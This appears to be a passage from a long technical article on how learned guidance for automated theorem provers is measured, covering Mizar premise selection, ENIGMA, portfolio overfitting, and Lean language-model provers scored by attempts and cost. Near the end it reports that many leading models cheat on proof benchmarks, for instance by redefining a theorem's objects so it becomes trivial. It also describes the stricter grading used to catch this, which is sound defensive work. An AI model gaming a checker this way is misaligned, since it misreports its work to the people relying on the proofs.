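Most of the proofs come early. The first combination runs for two seconds and proves 1,013 of the holdout theorems, or 35 percent. After 29 seconds the total is 1,436, and the remaining 391 seconds add only 254 more. The same system can therefore score 50 percent in half a minute or 58 percent in seven minutes.

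Short time limits are suitable because someone writing a formal proof wants advice within seconds. They also favour methods that start quickly. The neural networks in this portfolio run on graphics cards, through a server that keeps the models loaded, while the decision-tree models lose several seconds of their allotted time to loading. The limit counts only ordinary processor time, not the work of the graphics cards. Jakubův and colleagues call their newer hardware the main caveat to their result, but they don't think it matters much. On the development set, a 420-second portfolio of decision-tree models reached 55.6 percent, against 57.7 percent for the neural networks.

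Kaliszyk and Urban showed that most of an apparent gain in premise selection came from changes to the prover and time limit. Their best method proved 1,059 of 2,061 theorems. The best earlier result, on Alama and colleagues' nearly identical benchmark, was 823. But the new run used a different prover and allowed 30 seconds per theorem instead of five. When they repeated it with the old prover, time limit and machine, the count fell to 726, practically the same as the best older learner had achieved with the same number of premises.

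The library version also matters. Jakubův and colleagues deliberately used the same version of the Mizar library as the 2013 study. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) reports results for one language model, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, on miniF2F, a set of competition problems. With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 90 percent under Mathlib 4.9 but only 80 percent under Mathlib 4.19.

The software that connects a model to the proof assistant can also distort a score. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier tool for Lean rejected 21.1 percent of correct human-written proofs because it did not correctly reproduce the context they were written in. Their own tool rejected 1.4 percent. Such errors lower the proof count, and a reader would easily mistake them for failures of the learner.

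### How a portfolio overfits

Researchers usually build a portfolio greedily. They start with the method that proves the most theorems, then repeatedly add the one that proves the most of the remaining theorems, until the time is used up. Kaliszyk and Urban did this with 70 methods on a sample of 1,930 theorems, every thirtieth in the library. The first method proved 550 theorems, the next two added 83 and 61, and the fourteenth added only six.

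With 70 candidates to choose from, some method will prove six extra theorems by luck, but it may add nothing on other theorems. The 14 methods together proved 44.1 percent of the sample used to choose them, while the study's 14-method portfolio for the whole library proved 40.6 percent. Jakubův and colleagues treat this difference as overfitting, meaning that the portfolio fitted accidental features of the sample. The comparison is imperfect because the two lists of methods differ slightly. Still, the 3.5-point difference is larger than the sampling error of about 2.2 points for a sample of that size.

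The danger grows with the number of candidates, and by 2021 the group had several thousand strategies for the prover E alone. Their remedy was to test each portfolio on theorems that had played no part in building it:

1. Split the development set at random into two halves.
2. Build a greedy portfolio on one half and score it on the other.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and pick the 20 portfolios that are strongest and lose least on the unused half.
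4. Score each of the 20 on both halves of 80 new random splits.
5. Keep the one that most often reaches 59.5 percent.

The winner reached that level on 135 of the 160 halves. It proved 1,749 theorems in the full development set, or 60.4 percent, and then 58.36 percent of the holdout set. Its score fell by about 3.4 percent relative to the development set, compared with 8 percent in the earlier study.

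A drop of 2.0 points could be chance, since the 95 percent margin for sampling error in the difference between the two scores is about 2.5 points. The holdout set was still necessary because all the halves came from the same 2,896 theorems, so a portfolio that happened to suit the development set as a whole would have done well on most of the halves too.

### A test on new articles

Even a clean holdout set comes from the same articles as the training set. A learner could do well on it by knowing the vocabulary and conventions of those articles, and still fail on new mathematics. To check for this, Jakubův and colleagues used a later version of the Mizar library, which added 242 articles containing 13,370 theorems. More than half of these theorems involve terms absent from the older version. The researchers ran E with and without their learned guidance, ENIGMA, for 120 seconds per theorem.

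| Theorems | E with learned guidance | Standard E | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older library (57,880) | 34,528 (59.7%) | 22,119 (38.2%) | 56.1% |
| New articles (13,370) | 5,934 (44.4%) | 3,751 (28.1%) | 58.2% |

The guided prover's success rate fell from 59.7 to 44.4 percent because the new theorems are harder. Standard E's rate also fell by about a quarter, although it had learned nothing from the older articles. If the guidance had generalised poorly because it depended on remembering old theorems or the names of old concepts, its advantage over standard E should have shrunk, but it grew slightly.

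This is good evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, and stronger than a random split could provide. The model could have memorised the older library, since most of the 57,880 theorems were in its training data. However, the test used the human-premise setting, so it shows that the advice given during the search carried over to new articles, but not that premise selection would.

### Contest rules

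Contests fix these choices in advance for all entrants. In the annual CASC competition for automated provers, systems traditionally worked on each problem separately, so they could not learn from one problem and use the result on the next. The MPTP Challenge of 2006 made this possible. As Urban and Vyskočil describe it, the contest consisted of 252 related problems from the Mizar proof of one half of the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, a result about compactness in topology. Entrants had 21 hours in total, equal to five minutes per problem, and could divide the time as they liked. A system could therefore solve the easy problems first, learn from those proofs and return to the hard ones. The challenge had a human-premise division and a harder hammer division.

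The Mizar category of the CASC@Turing contest in 2012 also had an overall time limit for its 400 problems. Before the contest, the organisers released 1,000 other problems for training, together with their Mizar proofs and proofs found by Vampire. Entrants could spend weeks tuning their systems on these, but what the systems learned had to work on the 400 unseen problems.

CASC's division for large libraries supplied theorems without their proofs. Alama and colleagues compared this to running a web search contest without the links between pages, and they wanted contests to include the proofs.

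Both sets of problems for the 2012 contest came from Alama and colleagues' benchmark of 2,078 theorems. According to Kaliszyk and Urban, a program that generates search strategies for E soon used the 1,000 training problems to raise E's performance on the benchmark by 25 percent. Because the program tuned E on nearly half of the benchmark, part of that gain may not carry over to other theorems.

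## How does learned guidance work, and how much has it helped?

Learned guidance can select premises before a prover's search starts and advise the prover on which clause to process next during the search. A premise selector ranks the library once per theorem and can take a second to do it, while a clause model may have to score hundreds of thousands of clauses within a minute or so. Both kinds of guidance have raised proof counts a great deal since 2005, but improvements in provers, computers and portfolios over those years account for a good part of the best-known gains.

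### From formulas to features

Most older premise selectors first turn each formula into a list of features. Alama and colleagues use the symbols and terms that occur in the formula. The statement "x divides x·y + x", for example, has the symbols "divides", "·" and "+" and the terms "x·y" and "x·y + x". Kaliszyk and Urban got their best results with features in which one placeholder replaces every variable, so that "x·y" also matches "a·b". Their training data for the whole Mizar library contained several hundred thousand different features.

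Rare features are more informative than common ones. Two theorems that both mention equality may have nothing else in common, while two that both mention Fibonacci numbers are probably related. Blaauwbroek, Cerna and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning*, a survey of the field, describe a standard way to weight a feature f, known as inverse document frequency:

w(f) = log(N / n(f))

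Here N is the number of statements in the library and n(f) is the number that contain f. A feature that occurs in every statement has a weight of 0.

These features capture the wording of a statement better than its meaning. For example, a complex statement and its negation share nearly all their features. The countermodels that MaLARea collects help distinguish the two, because a statement and its negation have opposite truth values in every model.

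### Ranking premises for one conjecture

The nearest-neighbour method looks for earlier theorems that resemble the conjecture and recommends the premises from their proofs. It measures how similar an earlier theorem b is to the conjecture g by adding up the weights of their common features:

s(b, g) = Σ w(f), over all features f that b and g share

The k most similar theorems are the neighbours. Each fact a in the library then gets a score:

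relevance(a) = Σ s(b, g) / |D(b)|, over all neighbours b whose proofs use a

D(b) is the set of premises in the proof of b. Dividing by its size gives each premise less credit when the proof has many premises. If a is a neighbour, the method also adds the similarity of a itself, s(a, g). The survey's version also has two adjustable constants, both set to 1 here.

Suppose the conjecture is "x divides x·y + x", for whole numbers x and y. In an invented library of 1,000 statements, "divides" occurs in 10, and "·" and "+" occur in 100 each. With logarithms to base 10, the weights are 2, 1 and 1. For simplicity, only symbols count as features and only theorems with proofs count as neighbours. The three nearest are:

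| Neighbour | Shared symbols | Similarity | Premises in its proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: x divides x·y | divides, · | 3 | definition of "divides" |
| T2: if x divides y and z, it divides y + z | divides, + | 3 | definition of "divides", distributive law |
| T3: x·(y + 1) = x·y + x | ·, + | 2 | distributive law, x·1 = x |

The definition of "divides" gets 3 from T1 and 3/2 from T2, for a total of 4.5. The distributive law gets 3/2 from T2 and 2/2 from T3, for a total of 2.5. The fact that x·1 = x gets 1. T1, T2 and T3 score 3, 3 and 2 for their own similarity. From highest to lowest, the ranking is therefore the definition, T1 and T2 (tied), the distributive law, T3, and x·1 = x.

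A prover cannot prove the conjecture from the top four facts alone. The even numbers are a countermodel, because all four facts hold when "number" means "even number" but the conjecture fails. For example, 2·2 + 2 is 6, which is not 2 times an even number. Adding the fifth fact, T3, makes a proof possible. By T3, x·y + x equals x·(y + 1), and by T1, x divides that product. A selector that stopped at four facts would have made the proof impossible even though its ranking was sensible, which is why researchers usually try lists of several lengths.

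Naive Bayes uses the whole record of earlier proofs instead of a few neighbours. For each fact a, it estimates the probability that a proof of the conjecture will use a, given the conjecture's features. Up to a constant factor, the estimate is

score(a) = u(a) · Π [u(a, f) / u(a)], over all features f of the conjecture

where u(a) is the number of recorded proofs that use a, and u(a, f) is the number of those whose theorem contains f. Suppose 8 proofs use the definition of "divides". All 8 theorems contain "divides", 4 contain "·" and 2 contain "+". The score is 8 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1. Suppose also that 50 proofs use the commutative law of addition, and that 1 of those theorems contains "divides", 10 contain "·" and 40 contain "+". Its score is 50 × 1/50 × 1/5 × 4/5 = 0.16. The law is a far more popular premise, but it rarely helps with divisibility.

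The method is called "naive" because it multiplies the fractions as though the features occurred independently. Alama and colleagues show that, after taking logarithms, the comparison between "useful" and "not useful" is a weighted sum of the features, so two features together can never count for more than the sum of their separate weights. Their own learner, MOR (multi-output ranking), removes this restriction. It compares the whole conjecture with every earlier theorem, using a similarity measure called a kernel, and learns how much each comparison should matter for each premise. It also penalises complicated solutions to avoid fitting chance patterns in the training data.

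### Networks that ignore names

Naive Bayes counts the proofs that used a premise but ignores what the premise states, so without extra tricks it cannot score a new lemma that no proof has used. Other methods, such as the graph neural network that Jakubův and colleagues used for premise selection, take the conjecture and the premise together as input and estimate how likely the premise is to help.

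The network represents formulas as a graph with nodes for clauses, terms and symbols, and edges showing which parts occur in which. Each node starts with a list of numbers that depends only on its type. In each round, the network updates every node's numbers using those of its neighbours, so information spreads across the graph. After several rounds, the network scores each premise using the numbers at its node.

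The network doesn't use the names of symbols. It can recognise an addition sign only by how formulas use it, for instance from a premise that the order of its arguments doesn't matter. This lets it apply what it learned about one operation to another with similar properties, including one introduced in a new article. The encoding loses some information, however. According to Blaauwbroek and colleagues, the network can't distinguish f(s, t, s) from f(t, s, t).

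The positive training examples are the premises that a proof used, and the negative ones are the rest of the 512 candidates from the nearest-neighbour method. The network therefore learns mainly to correct that method's mistakes.

Jakubův and colleagues also combined several premise rankings into one. They found that a weighted harmonic mean of the positions worked best, because it favours a premise that any one method ranks very highly. For example, with equal weights, a premise that one method ranks 2nd and another ranks 100th gets a combined position of about 4, ahead of a premise that both rank 10th. An ordinary average would put the first premise at 51, behind the second.

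### Guiding the search itself

Even after premise selection, the prover may have hundreds of facts. E and Vampire work through the resulting clauses with the search loop described earlier, called the given-clause loop. In each round, the prover picks one waiting clause, the given clause, and simplifies it using the clauses already processed. If the given clause adds nothing, the prover drops it. Otherwise, the prover uses it to simplify the processed clauses and then draws inferences. It simplifies the resulting new clauses before adding them to the waiting ones.

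The choice of the given clause matters most. If the prover could always pick a clause that belongs to the eventual proof, it would not need to search. Provers without learning generally prefer small clauses and old ones, as *Some Experiments with Twee-Style Goal-Directedness* (2026) explains. They keep several queues, each with its own order, and *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025) describes how they take clauses from these in a fixed ratio. A queue ordered by age ensures that no clause waits forever, which a complete search requires.

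ENIGMA, the learned guidance for E, adds a queue ordered by a trained model. Its training examples are the clauses that E processed in finished searches. Clauses that appear in the proof are positive examples, and the rest are negative. Clauses that E generated but never processed get no label. In the search for a proof of the Fibonacci theorem described earlier, E processed 4,214 clauses and found a proof of 159 steps, so at most 4 percent of the examples from that search could be positive. A negative label is only a guess, since the clause might have led to a different proof.

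Jakubův and Urban (2019) describe a fast version of the model, built from decision trees. It breaks each clause into features, most of them short paths through the clause's structure. In the clause "x + 0 = x", one path runs from "=" to "+" to "0", and another from "=" to "+" to a variable. The model counts each kind of path in the clause. It also counts those in the conjecture, because a clause that helps prove one theorem may be useless for another. The Mizar library can produce over a million different features, so the program maps them to 32,768 positions, and some unrelated features share a position.

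A decision tree applies a series of tests to these counts and outputs a number. The model adds up the numbers from 200 trees and converts the total into a probability that the clause is useful. If the probability is at least one half, the clause gets a weight of 1. Otherwise it gets a weight of 10. E picks clauses with low weights first.

E can use the model to choose every clause, or alternate between the model and its ordinary strategy. Jakubův and Urban tried both on 57,880 Mizar theorems, with human-selected premises and ten seconds per theorem. The ordinary strategy proved 14,933. After one round of training, the model alone proved 16,574 but lost 2,723 of the theorems the ordinary strategy had proved. Alternating proved 20,366 and lost only 782. With more training, the difference almost disappeared, and the best versions proved 25,100 with the model alone and 25,397 with alternating.

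Deepire, a learned extension of Vampire, uses a neural network to evaluate each clause from its derivation alone, meaning the axioms and inference steps that led to it, and not from the clause's content. This is quick to compute. In one 504-second search, which ended in a proof of 1,193 steps about infinite ordinal numbers, running the network took only 18 seconds.

### The price of advice

Good guidance can be too slow to be useful, because a prover makes thousands of inferences in the time a complicated model needs for a few predictions. MaLeCoP, a prototype from 2011, is an extreme case. It guided leanCoP, a small prover that works backwards from the conjecture instead of using the given-clause loop. Urban and Vyskočil report that its naive Bayes adviser took about 1,000 times as long as one basic step of the prover, so MaLeCoP used it only at crucial points. This still shortened the average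 search on the MPTP Challenge problems by a factor of 20.

That factor counts inference steps and leaves out the time spent on advice. If advice cuts a search from 20,000 steps to 1,000, 19 requests for advice would take as long as the 19,000 steps saved. The experiment showed that the advice was good, but not that a user would get proofs any sooner. In a successor called FEMaLeCoP, a much faster version of naive Bayes ran inside the prover.

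A slower model can help E prove more theorems if it's accurate enough. In Jakubův and Urban's experiment, deeper decision trees reduced the number of clauses E generated per second from about 5,700 to 3,900, but E proved 1,644 more theorems in the same ten seconds.

Later versions of ENIGMA put fast filters before the slower graph network. In one search, E generated about 400,000 clauses while proving that the closure of the rational numbers between a and b is the whole interval from a to b. A fast model set aside 133,869 of them because their parent clauses seemed unlikely to combine usefully. A logical test for redundancy removed 83,871 more, and decision trees filtered out another 64,364. The graph network scored only the remaining 125,489.

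### Learning from newly found proofs

A learner that helps a prover find new proofs can train on those proofs and then help it find more. MaLARea made this loop its main method in 2007:

1. Run the prover on every problem with some choice of premises.
2. Add any proofs to the training data.
3. Retrain the learner and rank the premises again for the unsolved problems.
4. Run the prover with different numbers of top-ranked premises, and return to step 2.

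Systems that train on their own output usually risk reinforcing their mistakes. In learned proof guidance, a sound prover keeps invalid proofs out of the training data, although MaLARea once learned to exploit a contradiction among its premises.

The gains shrink from round to round. Kaliszyk and Urban started with Vampire's proofs of 27,842 Mizar theorems. Five further rounds of learning and proving added 1,677, 1,370, 710, 411 and 155 theorems.

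The loop can start without any proofs. Piotrowski and Urban (2018) tested this in *ATPBOOST* on 1,342 theorems that E could prove from human premises. E first ran with randomly ranked premises and proved 335 easy theorems. A decision-tree learner then trained on those proofs and ranked the premises again. By the end, the system had proved 1,150 theorems, or 86 percent, while a loop with a nearest-neighbour learner had proved 907. The percentage is high partly because the test excluded theorems that E couldn't prove even with human premises. The comparison of the two learners is still fair, since both were tested on the same theorems.

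### Why some correct proofs are better lessons

The loop produces many valid proofs of the same theorem, but some are more useful for training than others. Kühlwein and Urban had automatic proofs of 1,328 of the benchmark's 2,078 theorems, with an average of 6.7 different premise sets per theorem. They trained the same learner, MOR, on different selections of these proofs and compared how many theorems Vampire then proved with MOR's advice.

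Training on the proof with the fewest premises worked better than training on a random automatic proof. Combining the premises of several proofs made the results worse, though it gave the learner more information. One reason is that automatic proofs often contain unnecessary premises. If one proof uses p₁ and p₂ and another uses p₁, p₂ and p₃, the learner learns from the second to recommend p₃, which is unnecessary. Another reason is that the learner can mix premises from different proofs without recommending all the premises of any one proof. If a theorem follows from p₁ and p₂, or from p₃, p₄ and p₅, a learner trained on all five as one set may recommend p₁, p₃ and p₄, which are not enough for either proof.

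The best training proofs also depend on the prover, though this is not a firm rule. Vampire gained clearly from training on its own shortest proofs, while E gained much less from training on Vampire's. But Z3, another prover, gained at least as much as Vampire at some list lengths.

Piotrowski and Urban also found that training on short proofs works better, using a different learner. When it trained on the premises of all known proofs, the loop ended with 1,068 theorems proved. Training only on proofs with at most one premise more than the shortest raised the total to about that of their best variant, which proved 1,150. Their learner also needed negative examples, which are hard to choose because a premise that no known proof uses may be essential to a proof that nobody has found yet. They chose negative examples at random, and using 16 for every positive one gave 6 percent more proofs than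 using equal numbers.

How researchers turn a single proof into training examples also matters. Chvalovský, Korovin and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding an Instantiation Prover with Graph Neural Networks*, added learned clause selection to iProver, a prover that searches for contradictory instances of general statements. ENIGMA's models are usually trained on all the clauses processed by the end of a search, but in a real search they have to judge clauses when the prover has processed far fewer. The researchers therefore also trained on snapshots from the middle of searches. With networks of the same size, iProver proved 689 of 2,896 unseen Mizar theorems using the usual method and 1,017 using snapshots. A larger network raised this to 1,093, more than double the 500 that iProver proved without guidance. All these runs used human premises and 15 seconds per theorem, but the guided ones also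 had graphics cards to run the network.

### The results from 2005 to 2023

The table lists the main results on the Mizar library before the current generation of systems. Urban and Vyskočil report the first two, and the later ones come from Alama and colleagues, Kaliszyk and Urban, and Jakubův and colleagues.

| Year | Theorems tested | Source of premises | Time per theorem | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
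| 2005 | 12,529 | Human proofs | 20 s for each of two provers | 39% |
| 2007 | The same 12,529 | Human proofs | 60 s for each prover, with more provers | 61% |
| 2011 | 2,078 | Learner | 10 s | 40% |
| 2013 | 57,897 | Learner | 14 runs of 30 s | 40.6% |
| 2023 | 2,896 unseen | Learner | 420 s in total | 58.4% |
| 2023 | 57,897 | Any source | No common limit | 75.5% |

The theorems and the source of premises change from row to row, so the percentages do not form a single upward trend. For instance, the fall from 61 to 40 percent reflects the move to the much harder hammer setting and a different set of theorems. Only the two hammer results from 2013 and 2023 can be compared fairly directly.

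In 2003, Urban's first translation of Mizar gave a re-proving rate of 41 percent. This figure is less reliable than the 2005 one because SPASS found countermodels for 625 of the 27,449 problems, a sign of faults in the translation. The 2005 test used an improved translation, and the provers found no countermodels.

The 75.5 percent can also be compared with the 2013 total of 56.2 percent for all methods with human or learned premises. In the newer study, ENIGMA had reached 65.65 percent by June 2020, and adding the last ten points took another 15 months of experiments.

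In 2014 Urban publicly offered to bet up to 10,000 euros on predictions about the field's progress, including that by 2024 provers would automatically prove 60 percent of the Mizar theorems in the same setting. The 58.4 percent result fell just short, and Jakubův and colleagues describe this part of the bet as "largely completed".

### How much of the gain came from learning?

Learning played no part in the rise from 39 to 61 percent, because the premises came from the human proofs and the provers had no learned guidance. Newer versions of E and SPASS, better removal of redundant axioms and a tripled time limit brought the total to 52 percent. Adding two versions of Vampire and a hybrid of Vampire with another program's clause translator brought it to 61 percent.

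The 2011 experiment isolates the effect of learning much better, because Alama and colleagues kept the prover, the machine and the time limit the same. Vampire proved 548 theorems with SInE, which does not learn, 788 with naive Bayes and 824 with MOR. MOR's total is about 50 percent higher than SInE's and closes about half the gap between SInE and the result with human premises. The figures of 788 and 824 each combine two five-second runs with different numbers of premises, and the researchers picked the best pair after seeing the results. MOR's best single ten-second run still proved 45 percent more theorems than SInE.

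Much of the 2013 result came from running many methods. The best earlier score on the whole library was 18 percent, from a single method. Kaliszyk and Urban's best single method proved 27.3 percent, and the other 13 brought the total to 40.6 percent. Learning accounts for only part of the rise from 18 to 27.3 percent. The 2013 method had better training data from the feedback loop, but it also had a newer prover and 30 seconds instead of 20, though on a slower machine.

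For the 2023 study, one can compare guided and unguided provers that received premises from the same selectors. Jakubův and colleagues built the best 420-second portfolio they could for each prover on their 2,896 development theorems:

| Prover | Proved |
|---|---|
| E, automatic mode | 49.4% |
| Vampire, competition mode | 53.0% |
| E, 15 strategies tuned on Mizar | 54.6% |
| E with ENIGMA's graph networks | 57.7% |

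All four scores are probably slightly high, because the researchers chose the portfolios using the same theorems they were scored on. Even so, unguided provers came within a few points of the guided one. Most of the rise from 40.6 percent in 2013 must therefore have come from better premise selection (which is also learned), newer provers, tuned strategies and faster computers, but the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Learned clause selection added about 8 points to E's automatic mode but only 3 to the version with tuned strategies. A program had found those strategies by trial and error on earlier problems, so that baseline was already adapted to Mizar.

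Learned clause selection appears to help much more when it is compared with a single unguided strategy than with several. In Jakubův and Urban's experiment, guidance raised the number of theorems proved by 70 percent, from 14,933 to 25,397, with the same prover, hardware and ten-second limit. A computer three times as fast could not have produced this gain, since giving the unguided strategy 30 seconds raised its total by only 4 percent, to 15,554. But six unguided strategies, run for ten seconds each, together proved 22,068 theorems. The best guided strategy proved 26,107 in 60 seconds, 18 percent more.

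These tests had no holdout set, and the model trained on proofs of many of the theorems it then proved again. But memory alone cannot explain the gain, because the system had no proof of a new theorem to learn from until it found one.

### Recent results on Mizar, Isabelle and Lean

The newest large test confirms the size of the gain for a single strategy and that the gain shrinks in a portfolio. Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, trained a neural network to select clauses for Vampire. Their design combines the approaches of ENIGMA and Deepire. A graph network processes the problem once, at the start, and smaller networks then score each new clause by its structure and its derivation. Vampire keeps all clauses in a single queue ordered by score, with no ordinary strategy alongside.

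The researchers trained a separate model for each proof assistant's library and tested it on 5,000 other problems. They allowed 32 billion processor instructions per problem, or about 12 seconds. They limited instructions instead of time because many runs shared one machine and could slow each other down.

| Library | Default Vampire | With learned guidance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizar | 1,543 | 3,101 | 101% |
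| Isabelle | 2,178 | 2,715 | 25% |
| Coq | 399 | 772 | 93% |

The Mizar problems came with premises chosen by humans. The Isabelle problems came from Sledgehammer, Isabelle's hammer, and the Coq problems from a similar tool. The Coq test was the strictest, because its problems came from separate packages whose concepts the model had never seen. On Isabelle, the score on unseen problems stopped improving within ten rounds of training. The researchers suspect overfitting. They trained on 15,000 of some 276,000 available problems and plan to use more.

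A model trained on one library was usually worse than no guidance on another. The only exception was a model trained on the general TPTP collection, which helped on Mizar. But TPTP contains 1,840 problems from Mizar, and once the researchers removed these, the advantage disappeared. Chvalovský and colleagues suggest that the models mostly learn to handle the way each library's translation encodes its statements, and learn less about how to search for proofs in general. For example, Mizar and Isabelle problems express types very differently. ENIGMA's success on new Mizar articles is compatible with this explanation, since the new articles used the same translation as the old ones.

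A single model trained on all four collections did almost as well as the separate models, though training took 17 days. So one network can learn several encodings, but its training data must include examples of each.

In portfolios, the benefit was much smaller. After a 20-day search for good strategies, the best portfolio with both guided and unguided strategies solved 4.1 percent more problems than the best one without guidance. The advantage was 12.2 percent at about ten seconds, which is closer to how long a proof assistant user would wait. A varied set of unguided strategies already finds many of the proofs that guidance would add, and it finds more of them when given more time.

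Isabelle has had a hammer, Sledgehammer, since 2004. It combines fixed rules with nearest-neighbour selection, and *A Minimalist Proof Language for Neural Theorem Proving over Isabelle/HOL* (2025) adds a way for language models to suggest lemmas to it. Lean had no general hammer until Zhu, Clune and colleagues built LeanHammer around a new premise selector, LeanPremise (*Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, 2025).

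LeanPremise uses a small language model to turn the current goal and every available premise into vectors, or lists of numbers. It recommends the premises whose vectors are closest in direction to the goal's. The model is trained on goals paired with premises from human proofs, and learns to score these premises above others. The training data includes facts that Lean's automation used without the author naming them, because a hammer needs those too. The researchers also removed 479 elementary facts of logic from the candidates, because the model would otherwise keep recommending them and they don't help the hammer's own automation.

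LeanHammer first tries short proofs within Lean. If these fail, it translates the goal and the selected premises for an external prover, Zipperposition. If Zipperposition finds a proof, a prover inside Lean searches for its own, using only the premises in Zipperposition's proof. The final proof's correctness therefore doesn't depend on Zipperposition or the translation. Choosing premises takes about a second on an ordinary processor, and the whole process takes well under ten seconds on average.

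With LeanPremise, the hammer proved 21 percent more goals than with existing selectors. The rest of the hammer was the same, so the difference reflects the choice of premises.

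## How does the test work for language models that write proofs?

LeanHammer's learner recommends premises, and other programs find the proof. A language model can instead write the whole proof in Lean, and the kernel then accepts or rejects it. The model is then responsible for any failure, whereas the older tests could not show whether the learner or the prover was at fault. But the score depends heavily on how many attempts the model makes and on the feedback Lean returns between them.

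*A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the shift to language models. GPT-f, from 2020, read the current goal and wrote the next step, while a search program chose which partial proof to extend. Thor, from 2022, also learned when to hand a goal to a hammer. Baldur, from 2023, wrote a whole proof at once or repaired a failed one. The systems of 2026 do all of this in a loop.

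### From statement to accepted proof

A team at Google DeepMind built the loop in a very simple form. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe it as follows:

1. The model receives a Lean file that states the theorem, with the word "sorry" in place of the proof. Lean lets a file compile with this placeholder in it.
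2. The model edits the file, adding proof steps, lemmas or definitions of its own.
3. Lean compiles the file after each edit. If something is wrong, the model reads the error message and tries to fix the fault.
4. If a "sorry" remains at the end of the session, the model adds a comment on what it has learned, and a new session starts from that file.
5. If none remains, a separate program checks that the theorem is still the original one and that the proof adds no forbidden axioms. Only then does the proof count.

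One run of a fuller version dealt with a 1996 problem posed by Paul Erdős and others. The problem concerns sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether these sums make up a positive share of the whole numbers, as measured by lower density. The model's answer was no, and it split the proof into four lemmas. A specialised prover proved three of them but not the fourth, which contained the main difficulty. The model then broke the fourth into the smaller claims that some powers of 3 and 4 are nearly equal and that the sums leave large gaps around those powers. After a few more edits, the prover could prove every piece.

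Language models prove far more theorems when they can run Lean and use its error messages to revise their proofs. In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave two models 230 theorems to prove in a single reply, without tools or a chance to revise. GPT-5.6 Sol proved 6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash proved 3. In the full loop, which allowed both tools and revision, they proved 163 and 148. On a smaller panel of 72 tasks, the researchers kept the loop but removed both ways of running Lean. Sol's score fell from 43 or 44 to 4, and Gemini's fell from between 36 and 38 to 1. Removing only the tool for searching Mathlib made almost no difference.

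The score measures how well a model writes proofs when it can use a checker. This is a fair test of a tool for writing formal proofs, since its users will also have Lean, but we can learn little from it about how often the model's first draft is correct without the checker's help.

### How the score rises with the number of attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

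1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1 percent chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, its chance of finding at least one correct proof is 9.6 percent in ten attempts, 63 percent in 100 and over 99.99 percent in 1,000. A model that fails 99 times out of 100 can therefore get an almost perfect score if it is allowed enough attempts. This score is less misleading than it seems, because the kernel identifies correct proofs and nobody has to read the failed ones. If the proofs were in ordinary English, someone would have to read through them to find a correct one.

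Real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, so a model's score can depend heavily on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, and should be reported with it. Suppose that on each attempt a model has a 50 percent chance of solving each of 20 problems, a 1 percent chance for each of 30 others, and no chance for the remaining 50. Its expected score is about 10 percent at pass@1, 39 percent at pass@100 and 50 percent at pass@1,000, where it stops rising.

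Money has a similar effect. PutnamBench is a set of 672 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. In the leaderboard of January 2026, which *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces, one system appears three times:

| Aleph Prover's spending limit per problem | Solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 500 | $23 |
| $400 | 637 | $54 |
| $1,400 | 668 | $68 |

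If the averages cover all 672 problems, the first 500 solutions cost about $31 each, the next 137 about $150 each and the last 31 about $300 each.

Pass@k is hard to compare between systems because an "attempt" can mean very different things. On the same leaderboard, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 47 problems with 1,024 attempts per problem, while GPT-5 solved 28 with one attempt per problem that allowed ten tool calls. When a system repeatedly drafts a proof and checks it with Lean, one attempt may include hundreds of rejected drafts.

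This may be why repeating a long attempt adds so little. Arnal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol three times on their panel of 72 tasks. It solved 43, 44 and 43, and pass@3 was 45. If Sol had the same 60 percent chance of solving every task in each run, pass@3 would have been about 67. But it got the same result all three times on 69 tasks, so nearly all of them were either well within its reach or well beyond it. For systems like this, a budget in dollars is more informative than k, and Arnal and colleagues report how many tasks each model solves as the budget grows. However, dollar figures depend on the prices companies charge at the time.

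### The kernel's verdict as a training reward

Because a program can check the proofs, developers can also use the results for training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned a high reward. For proofs, the reward can be 1 if Lean accepts the attempt and 0 if it does not. This training needs theorem statements but no human proofs for the model to imitate. MaLARea already used a similar loop of proving and learning in 2007.

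The best-known case is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for Lean, which is the specialised prover in the Erdős example above. Tsoukalas and colleagues credit it as the first system to bring formal proving to International Mathematical Olympiad level through reinforcement learning. AlphaProof searches through possible proof steps and returns a proof, a disproof or a failure.

A system rewarded with 0 or 1 learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, because every failure earns the same reward. For such problems, AlphaProof can generate variants and train on them during the test. The system receives only verdicts on its own attempts, not answers, and the final proof is as valid as any other, so this training doesn't spoil the result as training on close relatives of a test question would in most fields. The extra training is better seen as part of the computation used to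 solve the problem.

Tsoukalas and colleagues faced the same difficulty in their fuller system, which had to choose among unfinished proofs. They had a cheaper language model rank the drafts by how clear, plausible and novel they seemed. These rankings can be wrong, but they only affect which draft the system works on next.

The same proof checker can safely train and grade a model if its kernel is sound and the theorem is stated correctly, because the model can then earn the reward only by proving the theorem. Using one judge for both is normally worrying. A model rewarded for convincing a particular person may learn that person's blind spots, and a test judged by the same person would not reveal it. The same problem arises if the checking software has a gap, because training rewards the model for finding the gap and a test with the same software counts the result as a success. The score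 then rises whether the model is proving theorems or exploiting the gap.

Checking proofs more strictly at grading time than during the attempt reduces this risk. Arnal and colleagues copy only the model's proof files into a fresh workspace, compare every statement with the original, restrict the axioms and replay each accepted proof in a second, independent kernel. They consider this necessary because many leading models tend to cheat, for example by using Lean's syntax to redefine the objects in a theorem so that it becomes trivial.

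### Competition problems have stopped separating the best systems

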